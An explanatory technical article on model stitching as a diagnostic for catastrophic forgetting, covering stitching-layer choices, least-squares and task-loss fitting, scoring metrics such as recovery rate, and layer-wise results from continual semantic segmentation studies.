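# Model stitching as a test of what a neural network retains after it is updated

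## What does stitching test when a network seems to have forgotten a task?

Model stitching is a method for comparing two neural networks. A researcher cuts both at the same depth, joins the early layers of one to the late layers of the other, and measures how well the hybrid performs a task. Researchers first used it to find out whether separately trained image classifiers relied on the same visual features. More recently, they have applied it to a single network before and after further training, to find out what happened to an ability that the training appears to have destroyed.

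### Forgetting as a fall in accuracy

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$. Each layer $f^{(l)}$ takes the numbers output by the layer below and computes new ones, called its activations for the given input. In many image networks, activations are grouped into channels, each showing how strongly a learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each place in the picture. The final layer, the head, turns the last activations into one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, the numerical settings inside the layers, in many small steps that reduce the error on the training examples.

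Suppose a network learns Task A and then trains on Task B without any Task A examples. Each training step is chosen only to reduce the error on Task B, so it can change weights that Task A depends on. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that even a little training on new data drastically impaired simple networks on the old data. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than forgetting in people. A lack of capacity does not explain it, since the same network can learn both tasks when training interleaves their examples.

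Forgetting is usually measured as the drop in Task A accuracy from the old network (the copy saved before Task B) to the updated network. For example, Chaudhury (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Erasure*, trained a small image network on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, and then on the other 50. Accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 75.0% to 39.2%, so by this measure the network forgot 35.8 percentage points. It still did far better than guessing, which would give 2%.

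The meaning of such a figure depends on the set-up. In task-incremental learning, the network receives a task label with each input. Task A can then keep its own head, which training on Task B does not change, as in Chaudhury's experiment. In class-incremental learning, a single head must choose among all classes, old and new, and training on Task B changes that head along with the rest of the network.

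### Why the fall is ambiguous

Accuracy measures whether a network's final answers are right, but not where in the network's processing things went wrong or whether the damage is permanent. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new facts continued, although no fact from the first set had reappeared. Only later did it slowly decline. Anyone who tested the model when recall was lowest would have concluded that it had lost facts that its weights still held.

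A drop in a network's accuracy on Task A has at least three possible explanations. The most serious is that the early layers no longer compute what Task A needs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature (a pattern that a layer detects) as a direction in the space of that layer's activations. Further training can shrink a feature's share of the activations to nothing, or turn its direction toward that of another feature. If the directions for fur and feathers become the same, later layers can't distinguish which of the two was in the picture.

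A milder possibility is that the early layers still compute the features but pass them on in a form that the later layers no longer process correctly. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give the example of a working network with a separate head for each task, in which the order of the features entering the Task A head is shuffled. The usual measure shows total forgetting, because every weight in the head now multiplies the wrong feature, yet the network has lost no information about the images. Masip and colleagues make the same distinction in their framework, where realigning the later computation recovers the performance if the features keep their full share of the layer's capacity.

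The problem may also lie in the head alone. In class-incremental learning, the head tends to favour the classes it was trained on most recently, an effect called task-recency bias. One observed cause, reported by Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Class-incremental learning*, is that the head's weights grow larger for new classes than for old ones. Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, tested whether the head was at fault using CIFAR-100, taught in five batches of 20 classes. After each batch, they froze all the feature layers and retrained only the last layer on the full training data for old and new classes. This improved final accuracy over all 100 classes by 20% without changing the features. In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025), a milder intervention, freezing the head's weights for classes absent from the current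 training data, removed much of the bias.

These explanations are compatible, and a real network probably shows a mixture of them. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) object to equating forgetting with a drop in accuracy and look at individual features instead. In their image networks, many features that seemed to have vanished after an update became active again once a linear map translated the new activations back into the old coordinates. Others did not come back, and recovery tended to weaken as the network was trained on more tasks. For a given drop in accuracy, it is therefore useful to ask how much of it each explanation accounts for, and at which layer.

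### What the hybrid adds

Stitching approaches that question by giving the updated early layers back their old audience. The updated network serves as the sender, which supplies the early layers, and the old network as the receiver, which supplies the late layers and the Task A head. The layer boundary at which the two meet is the cut point. For a cut after layer $\ell$, the hybrid computes

$$\hat{y}(x) = f^{\text{old}}_{>\ell}\bigl(S(f^{\text{updated}}_{\le \ell}(x))\bigr),$$

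where $S$ is either a stitching layer, a small transformation that the researcher fits between the two halves, or nothing at all. With nothing in between, the hybrid is a direct stitch.

Suppose a network has two parts, and Task A is telling birds from cats. The early part turns a photograph into two activations, one for feathers and one for fur. The late part outputs "bird" if the feather activation is larger and "cat" if the fur activation is larger. We then train the network on trucks and ships, and afterwards it does badly on birds and cats. Next, we feed the output of the updated early part into the old late part. The table uses invented numbers to show three things that might have happened to the early part.

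| Updated early part | Output for a bird | Output for a cat | Direct stitch | With a stitching layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before on Task A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | right on both | not needed |
| Two channels swapped | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | wrong on both | right on both |
| Distinction gone | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | no better than chance | no better than chance |

If the direct stitch works, the fault lies somewhere in the updated late part. If the direct stitch fails but a stitching layer that swaps two numbers repairs it, the information was present in another arrangement. If the early part gives the same output for birds and cats, nothing placed after it can tell them apart. Chaudhury sets out the same three predictions for full-sized networks, where the outcomes come in degrees. The old head stays unchanged, so a recovery cannot come from a new classifier that has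 relearned the task. Davari and colleagues instead used a linear probe, which trains a new linear classifier on the frozen features. The probe shows whether a new classifier could use the updated features, whereas the stitch shows whether the old head still can.

The hybrid ends in the old head. In the class-incremental case, that head has no outputs for trucks or ships, so any bias toward those classes disappears wherever the cut falls. If an early cut restores Task A accuracy, the updated late layers may be processing the features wrongly, or the updated head may be favoring the new classes over the old. Moving the cut to just before the head distinguishes the two explanations, because everything except the head then comes from the updated network. If Task A accuracy returns, the updated head caused the drop. In the task-incremental case, the Task A head has not changed, so a biased head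 can't explain the drop. A direct stitch just before the head is the updated network itself and gives the same lowered score.

Stitching does not detect inter-task confusion, one of the causes of poor scores that Kalb and Beyerer (2022) list in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, following Masana and colleagues. A network that never trains on two classes together may never learn the features that tell them apart. For example, a network that learns the class "bus" in one step and "train" in the next may confuse the two. This lowers the score on buses, but it is a failure to learn something new, and stitching misses it because the old head in a hybrid never has to choose between buses and trains.

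### From separate networks to one network before and after an update

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether differently trained image networks capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on the ImageNet photograph collection. They replaced its early layers with those of other networks, fitted a stitching layer of linear filters at the join, and called the results "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the standard layered design for images). Joining the networks after the first layer did not raise the error, even when the sender had been trained to classify scenes instead of objects. Joining them after the fifth layer raised it to 50% with a sender also trained on ImageNet and to 65% with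 the scene network. With no filters at the join, error was above 99%.

Despite that last figure, the fitted hybrids show that the networks do have something in common. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that direct plugging-in fails even between two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons. That order is arbitrary, because shuffling a layer's neurons and rearranging the next layer's incoming weights to match doesn't change the network's outputs. Nothing makes two training runs with different random starting weights arrive at the same order. Using a simple stitching layer to correct for such differences, Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts could be substituted for one another with an increase in error of at most about 3%. They proposed stitching as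 a general tool for comparing what networks have learned.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues independently developed much the same method in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). They divide a network at a chosen layer into a representation map, from input to activations, and a task map, from activations to answer, and test whether one network's task map can work from another's representation map. To argue for this test over the common alternative, a statistical index of how alike two sets of activations are, they cite earlier work on sequential training in which such an index stayed constant while accuracy on the previous tasks dropped drastically. An index can miss a change that matters to the later layers, but running those layers on the other network's activations and scoring the output can reveal it.

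Kalb and Beyerer used the same tools to make a different comparison. Their network labelled every pixel of a photograph, first with 15 object classes and then, after an update, with five more. They joined the updated network's early layers to the old network's late layers, tested the hybrid on the original classes, and found that most of the damage was in the later layers. They left out the stitching layer because they had noticed that the two networks' activations were already very similar, which they attributed to the updated network starting from the old network's weights.

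Starting from the same weights makes a failed direct stitch more informative. When the update begins, channel 17 is identical in both networks, and training then changes it in small steps. It may grow stronger or weaker, or pick up some of what its neighbours detect, but there is no particular reason for it to swap places with channel 40. A direct stitch between separately trained networks fails almost regardless of what they have learned, so that failure is uninformative. If a direct stitch fails between an old network and its own update, the failure is evidence that the activations have moved away from what the old late layers can use. The channels are still only expected to correspond, however. A long update, or a Task B very unlike Task A, could blend them until few match, and a direct stitch would then fail on features that a fitted layer could still line up. For this reason Chaudhury,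 who also starts from shared weights, runs each hybrid with and without a stitching layer.

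## How is the old network joined to the updated one, and how is the result scored?

A stitching experiment on forgetting needs two saved copies of one network, from before and after the update, and a supply of Task A examples. The steps are:

1. Train the network on Task A. Save all its weights, including those of the Task A head, and measure its accuracy on Task A test data. This copy is the old network.
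2. Train the network further on Task B. Save the result as the updated network and measure its Task A accuracy in the same way.
3. Choose a cut point. Take the early layers from the updated network and the late layers, with the Task A head, from the old one.
4. Freeze both halves, so that no later step can change their weights.
5. Pass some Task A training examples, the anchor examples, through both networks as far as the cut point, and record the two sets of activations.
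6. Use the recordings to fit a stitching layer that turns the updated activations into ones the old late layers can process. (For a direct stitch, skip steps 5 and 6.)
7. Score the hybrid on Task A test data that played no part in the fitting.

With $T$ for the stitching layer (the $S$ of the earlier formula), the hybrid is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \text{old-late}\bigl(T(\text{updated-early}(x))\bigr).$$

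Both copies have the same architecture, so the cut falls after the same layer in each. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add their result to their own input. Part of the signal bypasses any cut inside a block, so it is simplest to cut between blocks, as Bansal and colleagues did. Researchers usually repeat the experiment at several depths, and they can check their code against the shallowest and deepest cuts, where the results are known in advance. A cut before the first layer leaves the old network intact. A direct stitch just before a separate Task A head gives the updated network itself, and in Chaudhury's CIFAR-100 experiment both scored 39.2%.

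Step 4 matters because a researcher who retrained the late layers would no longer be testing the early ones. Bansal and colleagues tried this with the early layers of an untrained network and found that retraining everything above the join can hide the difference between a trained network and an untrained one.

Each anchor photograph passes through both copies of the network, producing paired activations. Chaudhury balances the anchor examples across the Task A classes so that a few classes don't dominate the fit. In a convolutional network, a small number of images can supply many pairs, because every position in the picture gives its own pair. At a layer that divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid, 100 images give 6,400 pairs. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used 100 images for this step, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025),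 in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, used 500.

### The reverse pairing

The two networks can also swap roles, giving updated-late($T$(old-early($x$))). This hybrid tests whether the updated late layers can still do their part of Task A when given the kind of activations they received before the update. If they can, the loss of accuracy must come from changes in the early layers.

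Without a stitching layer, making either hybrid means putting some saved weights back into the updated network. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) called this a layer reset in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained image classifiers on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. They then reset a block of neighbouring layers to its weights from before the second task. Resetting the highest layers, apart from the head, gives the usual hybrid of updated early layers and old late layers, while resetting the lowest layers gives the reverse. Accuracy on the first task rose much more when they reset the highest layers than when they reset the lowest.

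Both direct stitches may do worse than the updated network even when nothing is missing from either half. Suppose that training on Task B doubles the strength of one channel in the early layers and halves the weight that the late layers give it. The two changes cancel, so the updated network works as well as before. But the channel has twice its original effect in the usual hybrid and half in the reverse pairing, so both may perform worse. A stitching layer that rescaled the channel would repair both.

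In the class-incremental case, the reverse pairing also ends in the updated head. Any bias in that head towards the new classes lowers the pairing's score, so a poor score alone doesn't show that the late feature layers are the cause.

### How much the stitching layer may change

The choice of $T$ determines which changes count as harmless. For example, if $T$ can only rescale channels, a network whose channels have changed order will fail the test. Let $h$ be the row of $c$ activations that the updated early layers produce at one position in the image.

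The strictest choice is to use no stitching layer, $T(h) = h$, so the old late layers receive the updated network's activations unchanged.

A scale and an offset for each channel allow a little more:

$$T(h)_k = s_k h_k + b_k.$$

This layer corrects channels that have become stronger or weaker, or whose values have all shifted by the same amount. It cannot move information between channels. Chaudhury uses such a layer as the smaller of two kinds of "transport key", a stitching layer that realigns a network with its earlier version.

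Treating a change of scale as harmless has a good mathematical basis. Many networks follow each layer with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Doubling a channel before the ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterwards, and the next layer can cancel the change by halving the weights it applies to that channel. The same holds for any positive factor, and for reordering the channels. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, show that for ReLU these are the only invertible linear changes that can be moved from before the function to after it. They also stitched separately trained CIFAR-10 networks using only reordering and positive scaling. At most layers the stitched networks lost less than about 10% in accuracy, but stitching layers that could mix channels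 freely did noticeably better, so networks from different random starts differ by more than the order and scale of their channels.

An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the whole space of activations:

$$T(h) = hQ, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I.$$

A rotation can mix channels, and reordering them is a special case. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that it preserves every distance and angle between the activations of different inputs. It therefore can't stretch one channel relative to another, which the scale and offset can do. To get round this, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, first standardise every channel in both networks to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then fit the rotation and convert the result back to the receiver's scale.

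The most general of the usual choices is an affine map,

$$T(h) = hW + b,$$

where $W$ is any $c \times c$ matrix. It includes all the others. In a convolutional network it takes the form of a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same $W$ and $b$ at every position in the picture. In a transformer, which handles an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, it applies them to every token. It can combine channels in any proportion, but it can't carry information from one part of the picture to another. Bansal and colleagues tried convolutions up to 9×9, which do combine neighbouring positions, and found that this hardly changed the error of the hybrid. They preferred the 1×1 version because it can be absorbed into the layer next to it, which leaves a hybrid with the same architecture as the networks it came from.

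For a layer with 64 channels, a scale and offset per channel has 128 degrees of freedom, an orthogonal map has 2,016, and an affine map has 4,160.

A freer map doesn't always score better on new data. Maiorca and colleagues connected the features of one pre-trained image network to a classifier trained on the features of another. On CIFAR-100, a classifier with its own network's features averaged 76% accuracy. With another network's features, it averaged 7% without a map, 71% with an orthogonal map, 68% with an affine map and 62% with a linear map (an affine map without the offset). The results varied so much between pairs of networks that the order of the three maps may not be meaningful. It is still plausible that the freer maps fitted some of the noise in the anchors, since there were only about as many anchors as channels.

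Some researchers use stitching layers that are more flexible than affine maps. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined large, separately trained vision models and found that a small two-layer network usually made a better stitching layer than a linear map. To check whether the extra layer alone explained the gains, they also inserted the same layer into each model on its own, and the hybrids usually did better than these controls. A study of forgetting has to guard against a similar problem, because a sufficiently powerful stitching layer could learn to compute Task A features itself. The hybrid would then succeed whether or not the updated network had kept them.

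### Two ways to fit it

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two methods of fitting the stitching layer. Direct matching fits the layer so that its output resembles the old network's activations, while task-loss matching fits it so that the hybrid gives the right answers.

For direct matching, put the anchor activations from the updated network into a matrix $U$, with one row for each image and position and one column for each channel. Put the old network's activations for the same images and positions into a matrix $O$. The task is then to find the matrix that brings $U$ as close as possible to $O$:

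$$\min_W \lVert UW - O \rVert_F^2,$$

where the expression inside the minimum is the sum of the squared differences over all the entries. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

$$W^{*} = U^{+}O,$$

where $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$. If no channel in $U$ is an exact linear combination of the others, $U^{+} = (U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$. Adding a column of ones to $U$ supplies the offset $b$.

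The more restricted maps have exact solutions too. For a scale and offset per channel, each channel gets its own straight-line fit. If $u_k$ and $o_k$ are the updated and old activations of channel $k$,

$$s_k = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(u_k, o_k)}{\operatorname{var}(u_k)}, \qquad b_k = \bar{o}_k - s_k\bar{u}_k.$$

If the map must be orthogonal, the best rotation or reflection is $Q = PR^{\top}$, where $P$ and $R$ come from the singular value decomposition $U^{\top}O = P\Sigma R^{\top}$. Finding $Q$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

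Direct matching needs anchor images and both saved networks, but no labels. Fitting an orthogonal map may not even require knowing which activations came from the same image. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) describes a method for aligning two networks of identical design without this information. In many cases, its hybrids were about as accurate as those built with a Procrustes fit to 1,024 known pairs of activations. A study of forgetting already has such pairs, so it has little reason to do without them.

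Direct matching weights errors in all channels equally, even though the late layers may be almost unaffected by one channel and very sensitive to small differences in another. In models with 24 layers, Mai and colleagues found that direct matching brought the stitched activations very close to the target at the join, but the gap was much larger by the final layer, especially when the cut was early. The frozen layers had apparently amplified the small errors.

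Mai and colleagues therefore fitted the stitching layer to the features at the end of the network instead. Applied to an old and an updated network, their method would minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl\lVert g\bigl(T(u(x_i))\bigr) - g\bigl(o(x_i)\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $u(x)$ and $o(x)$ are the updated and old activations at the cut point, and $g$ is the part of the old network between the cut and the final features. Athanasiadis and colleagues go further and match the activations at every layer from the cut up to the one before the output. Neither method needs labels, but both require gradual training instead of a single calculation.

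Task-loss matching takes the labels $y_i$ of the Task A training examples and minimises the error of the hybrid's answers:

$$\min_T \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\Bigl(\text{old-late}\bigl(T(\text{updated-early}(x_i))\bigr),\, y_i\Bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Training calculates how changes to $T$ affect the final output through the frozen late layers, and adjusts $T$ to reduce the loss. A variant replaces each image's label with the old network's output, so it needs no labelled data and rewards the hybrid for imitating the old network, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two versions gave closely related results, but Athanasiadis and colleagues found that they can behave differently.

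Training proceeds step by step, so the starting point can affect the result. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers from 50 random starting points and from 50 least-squares solutions. Some random starts got stuck at poor solutions, but the least-squares starts did consistently well. Mai and colleagues saw a larger effect when they cut after the second of 24 layers. Task-loss matching from a random start reached 25.1% accuracy on a satellite-image task. The same kind of stitching layer reached 51.7% when they first matched the final features and then trained on the labels. A low score after task-loss matching can therefore result from either a lack of usable features or a failure to find a good $T$.

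Task-loss matching usually gives the higher score. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-20, a small residual network, it brought hybrids of separately trained networks close to the accuracy of the originals. Direct matching did fairly well at several layers but failed badly at others. But the higher score is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity found that $T$ can reach it by producing activations unlike any the old network produced.

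### A two-channel example

The choice of stitching layer is easiest to follow with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose the old network has two channels, $a$ and $b$, at the cut point, and produces these activations for four Task A inputs:

$$(1,0), \quad (0,1), \quad (2,1), \quad (1,2).$$

The old late layers choose class 1 if the first channel is larger and class 2 if the second is larger. They classify all four inputs correctly, so the correct answers are 1, 2, 1, 2. For simplicity, the example uses the same four inputs for fitting and scoring, and fits by direct matching. The table shows how many answers are right after each of three possible updates.

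| Updated activations | Direct stitch | Scale and offset per channel | Orthogonal map | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5a,\ 3b)$ | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| $(b,\ a)$ | 0 of 4 | ties only | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| $(a+b,\ a+b)$ | ties only | ties only | ties only | ties only |

In the first row, the update has halved one channel and tripled the other. The third input, once (2, 1), now gives (1, 3), so the old rule misclassifies it, though it still classifies the other three inputs correctly. Multiplying the first channel by 2 and the second by 1/3 restores the old activations exactly. The best-fitting orthogonal map can only turn the points, and it moves the third input to about (2.19, 2.28), which is still just on the wrong side.

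In the second row, the channels have changed places and every answer is wrong. A fit with one scale and offset per channel can't fix this. The first channel of the updated network reads 0, 1, 1, 2 on the four inputs, and the fit has to turn these into the old values 1, 0, 2, 1. The two sets of numbers have zero covariance, so the best straight line is flat and gives 1 for every input. The same happens in the second channel, so the stitching layer always outputs (1, 1), which is a tie under the old rule. If the rule broke ties by always choosing the same class, it would get 2 of 4 right. An orthogonal or affine map can swap the channels back.

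Fitting with labels changes this result. If each channel has a scale of −1 and an offset of 2, the swapped activations become (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four answers are now right, although no information has moved between channels. The activations still differ from the old ones, because the first input now has the values that the third used to have. The simple rule in the example still gives the right answers, but a real set of late layers might respond quite differently to such values.

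In the third row, both channels carry only the sum. The first two inputs both produce (1, 1) and the last two both produce (3, 3), although the inputs in each pair belong to different classes. Nothing after the cut can tell the inputs in a pair apart, so no stitching layer, fitted with or without labels, can classify more than 2 of the 4 inputs correctly.

Real layers have dozens or hundreds of channels, and an update may combine all three changes in different proportions. Comparing the scores of several stitching layers at the same cut point helps separate them. If a scale and offset are enough, the channels have kept their roles and changed mainly in strength. If only a map that mixes channels works, the update has spread the features across the channels in a new way.

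### Three scores

The simplest way to score a hybrid is to compare its errors with those of the receiver, which in this case is the old network. Bansal and colleagues call the difference the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{error}_{\text{stitched}} - \text{error}_{\text{old}}.$$

The formal definition of the penalty uses the best possible stitching layer of the chosen kind. In practice, the layer is trained on the training data and the error is measured on test data, so imperfect training can make the penalty look larger than it is. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that the hybrid, which has the updated early layers in place of the old ones, makes three more mistakes per hundred images than the old network. A negative penalty means that the hybrid makes fewer mistakes than the old network.

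Csiszárik and colleagues divide instead of subtracting:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{stitched}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}}.$$

Both scores compare the hybrid with the old network, as *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) does for direct stitches. Neither accounts for how well the updated network does on its own. Relative accuracy can also mislead, because a hybrid that only guesses still scores above zero. On a task with two equally common classes, such a hybrid would have a relative accuracy of 56% if the old network's accuracy were 90%.

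Chaudhury's recovery rate includes the updated network and asks how much of the lost accuracy has come back:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{stitched}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{updated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{updated}}}.$$

The recovery rate is 0% if the hybrid does no better than the updated network and 100% if it matches the old one. When the penalty is a difference in accuracy, the recovery rate equals 1 − (penalty / amount forgotten).

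The scores can give very different impressions of the same hybrid. With a fitted stitching layer after the last stage, Chaudhury's CIFAR-100 hybrid classified 38.6% of the Task A images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the old network and 39.2% for the updated one. Its recovery rate is −1.7%, because it was slightly less accurate than the updated network without stitching. Its penalty is 36.4 points, and its relative accuracy is 51%, which on its own might suggest that stitching had restored about half of the ability.

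The recovery rate becomes unstable when the network has forgotten little. Suppose the Task A test set contains 5,000 images and accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, or 50 images. If the hybrid happens to get ten more images right, its recovery rate rises by 20 percentage points. In Chaudhury's experiment, where accuracy fell by 35.8 points, the same ten images would change the rate by about half a point. If accuracy hasn't changed at all, the denominator is zero and the rate is undefined. If training on Task B has improved Task A accuracy, the denominator is negative, and a hybrid that beats the updated network gets a negative score.

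When the updated network has actually forgotten something, a negative recovery rate means that the hybrid does worse than the updated network. This can happen because the updated early and late layers changed together and may still suit each other better than either suits the old network. Chaudhury's direct stitch after the third stage scored 28.5%, compared with 39.2% for the updated network, which gives a recovery rate of about −30%. A fitted layer at the same point raised accuracy to 46.4%, so the early layers still carried information that the direct stitch did not use.

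A rate above 100% means that the hybrid beats the old network. When the margin is small, chance differences in the test set may explain it. A stitching layer fitted with labels may also have learned something about Task A that the old network hadn't learned, or the update may have improved the early features. Bansal and colleagues saw a comparable gain between separate networks. The error fell when they put early layers trained on 25,000 images under late layers trained on 10,000. However, the absence of such a gain doesn't rule out an improvement, because the old late layers learned to use the old features and may be unable to take advantage of better ones. Kalb and Beyerer point out that their direct stitches show how far the activations have changed but not whether later training has helped the earlier task.

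All three scores also leave out which images the hybrid classifies correctly. Two networks can both reach 70% accuracy while making different mistakes. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore compare the hybrid's class probabilities with the receiver's, image by image. In a study of forgetting, this would show whether the hybrid has regained the old network's specific answers or only its overall accuracy.

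Whichever score is used, publishing the three accuracies behind it lets readers check it for errors. For the fitted layer after the third stage, Chaudhury reports a recovery rate of 50.3%, but the printed accuracies of 46.4%, 39.2% and 75.0% give 20.1%, so at least one of the four figures must be wrong.

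## Which layers stop serving the old task?

Repeating the stitch at every depth gives a profile of the network, with one score per cut point. Kalb and Beyerer published two early studies of this kind, in 2022 and 2023, using direct stitches on networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The hybrids failed mainly at late cuts when the update added new classes, but were already failing after the first layers when it added new weather conditions.

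Both studies score networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that the network and the correct labelling both assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes.

### New classes and a changed background

The 2022 study used ERFNet, a small network whose encoder turns a photograph into features and whose decoder turns those features into a label for each pixel. Kalb and Beyerer chose it partly because small networks forget more, which makes the causes of forgetting easier to see. Task A covered 15 object classes from the PascalVOC photograph collection, plus a background class for everything else. Task B added the remaining five object classes.

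In the "disjoint" setting, the photographs for Task B can still show people, horses and other Task A objects. But only the five new classes have their own labels, and everything else is labelled as background. Training therefore penalises the network for recognising horses, as it learned to do in Task A.

After plain fine-tuning (further training with nothing to protect Task A), mIoU on the old classes was 4.6%, compared with 55.7% for a network trained on all 20 classes at once. The lower figure is close to a floor, since a network that scored 74% on the background and zero on all 15 old object classes would get the same average. *Principles of Catastrophic Forgetting for Continual Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (Kalb, 2024), a doctoral thesis that revisits both studies, reports the same update for four other architectures, all of which scored between 4.5% and 4.7%. Scores this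 low can't show whether one network has kept more than another.

Hybrids of the old and updated networks can show which layers stop serving the old task. Kalb and Beyerer wanted to measure activation drift, the change in a layer's output for the same input. They joined the networks without a stitching layer because the activations were already similar and a stitching layer would have undone part of the drift. Kalb later tested the hybrids both with and without a fitted stitching layer. The fitted layer generally raised the scores but didn't change their pattern across the cuts. At two cuts in the decoder, the direct stitch scored higher. A fitted layer can always copy its input unchanged, so the fitting must have missed a better solution at those cuts.

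Hybrids cut within the first few layers kept almost all of the old network's mIoU, whichever training method had produced the update. When the cut was deeper in the encoder, hybrids kept only about 30% of the initial mIoU after plain fine-tuning, but about 90% after elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or memory aware synapses (MAS). Both methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for Task A, but MAS judges a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's output. The networks updated with EWC and MAS still scored only 28.1% and 30.6% on the old classes, about half of what joint training achieved, so most of the damage was beyond the encoder.

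For fine-tuning, EWC and MAS, much of the drop in score came when the cut moved from just after layer 17 to just after layer 18, in the decoder. (In Kalb's thesis, these are layers 18 and 19.) The two hybrids differ only in layer 18, which comes from the old network in the first and the updated network in the second. In the MAS example that Kalb and Beyerer show, the first hybrid still labels people and horses correctly, while the second labels the same regions as background. The features for a person were still present after layer 17, but the updated layer 18 used them as evidence for background.

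Kalb and Beyerer attributed this to the labels in Task B, and they tested the explanation by changing the loss. Suppose a pixel belongs to a horse, its label is "background", and the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.90 and "background" 0.05. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, which pushes the network hard towards calling horses background. A correction that Cermelli and colleagues had proposed, the unbiased cross-entropy, allows for the possibility that a pixel marked "background" shows an old object. For such pixels, it replaces the background probability with

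$$\hat{q}_{\text{background}} = q_{\text{background}} + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old objects}} q_k.$$

The loss for the horse pixel falls to $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, and most of the pressure disappears.

With this loss, old-class mIoU rose from 28.1% to 48.2% for EWC and from 30.6% to 45.8% for MAS, and the break between layers 17 and 18 disappeared for MAS. This is good evidence that the background labels caused the break. Plain fine-tuning improved only from 4.6% to 10.4%, so something else caused most of the harm there.

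A further experiment removed old objects from the Task B photographs, so that no horse could be labelled "background". Plain fine-tuning still left old-class mIoU at 5.1%, almost the same as when the photographs included old objects. But the damage lay at different depths, with much more drift in the middle of the encoder when old objects were absent. Kalb and Beyerer infer that old objects help to keep the encoder's features stable when they reappear, even under the wrong label.

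Architecture also matters. Kalb compared DeepLabV3+ with U-Net, using the same encoder design in both. U-Net has extra connections that carry early features directly to the decoder, and its early layers drifted more. With the corrected loss, DeepLabV3+ reached 32.0% on the old classes and U-Net reached 14.0%.

### Surviving features may not separate old classes from new

A hybrid can't reveal inter-task confusion, because its old decoder never has to separate old classes from new ones. To measure this confusion, Kalb and Beyerer froze the updated encoder, retrained the decoder with labels for all 20 classes, and computed mIoU over all of them.

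The table gives the results for the disjoint setting, in per cent, and includes two more training methods. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the updated network to imitate the old network's outputs on the new photographs, and replay mixes in 20 stored examples of each old class.

| Training on Task B | Old classes | Old classes, corrected loss | All classes | All classes, decoder retrained |
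|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 27.9 |
| EWC | 28.1 | 48.2 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| MAS | 30.6 | 45.8 | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| LwF | 44.4 | 45.3 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| Replay | 42.2 | 47.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Joint training | 55.7 | – | 53.8 | 54.6 |

Retraining the decoder tripled the score for plain fine-tuning, so even that encoder had kept features that its own decoder was misusing. But fine-tuning, EWC and MAS still scored lower than LwF and replay. Their retrained decoders still confused buses, cars and boats with trains, and cows and horses with sheep.

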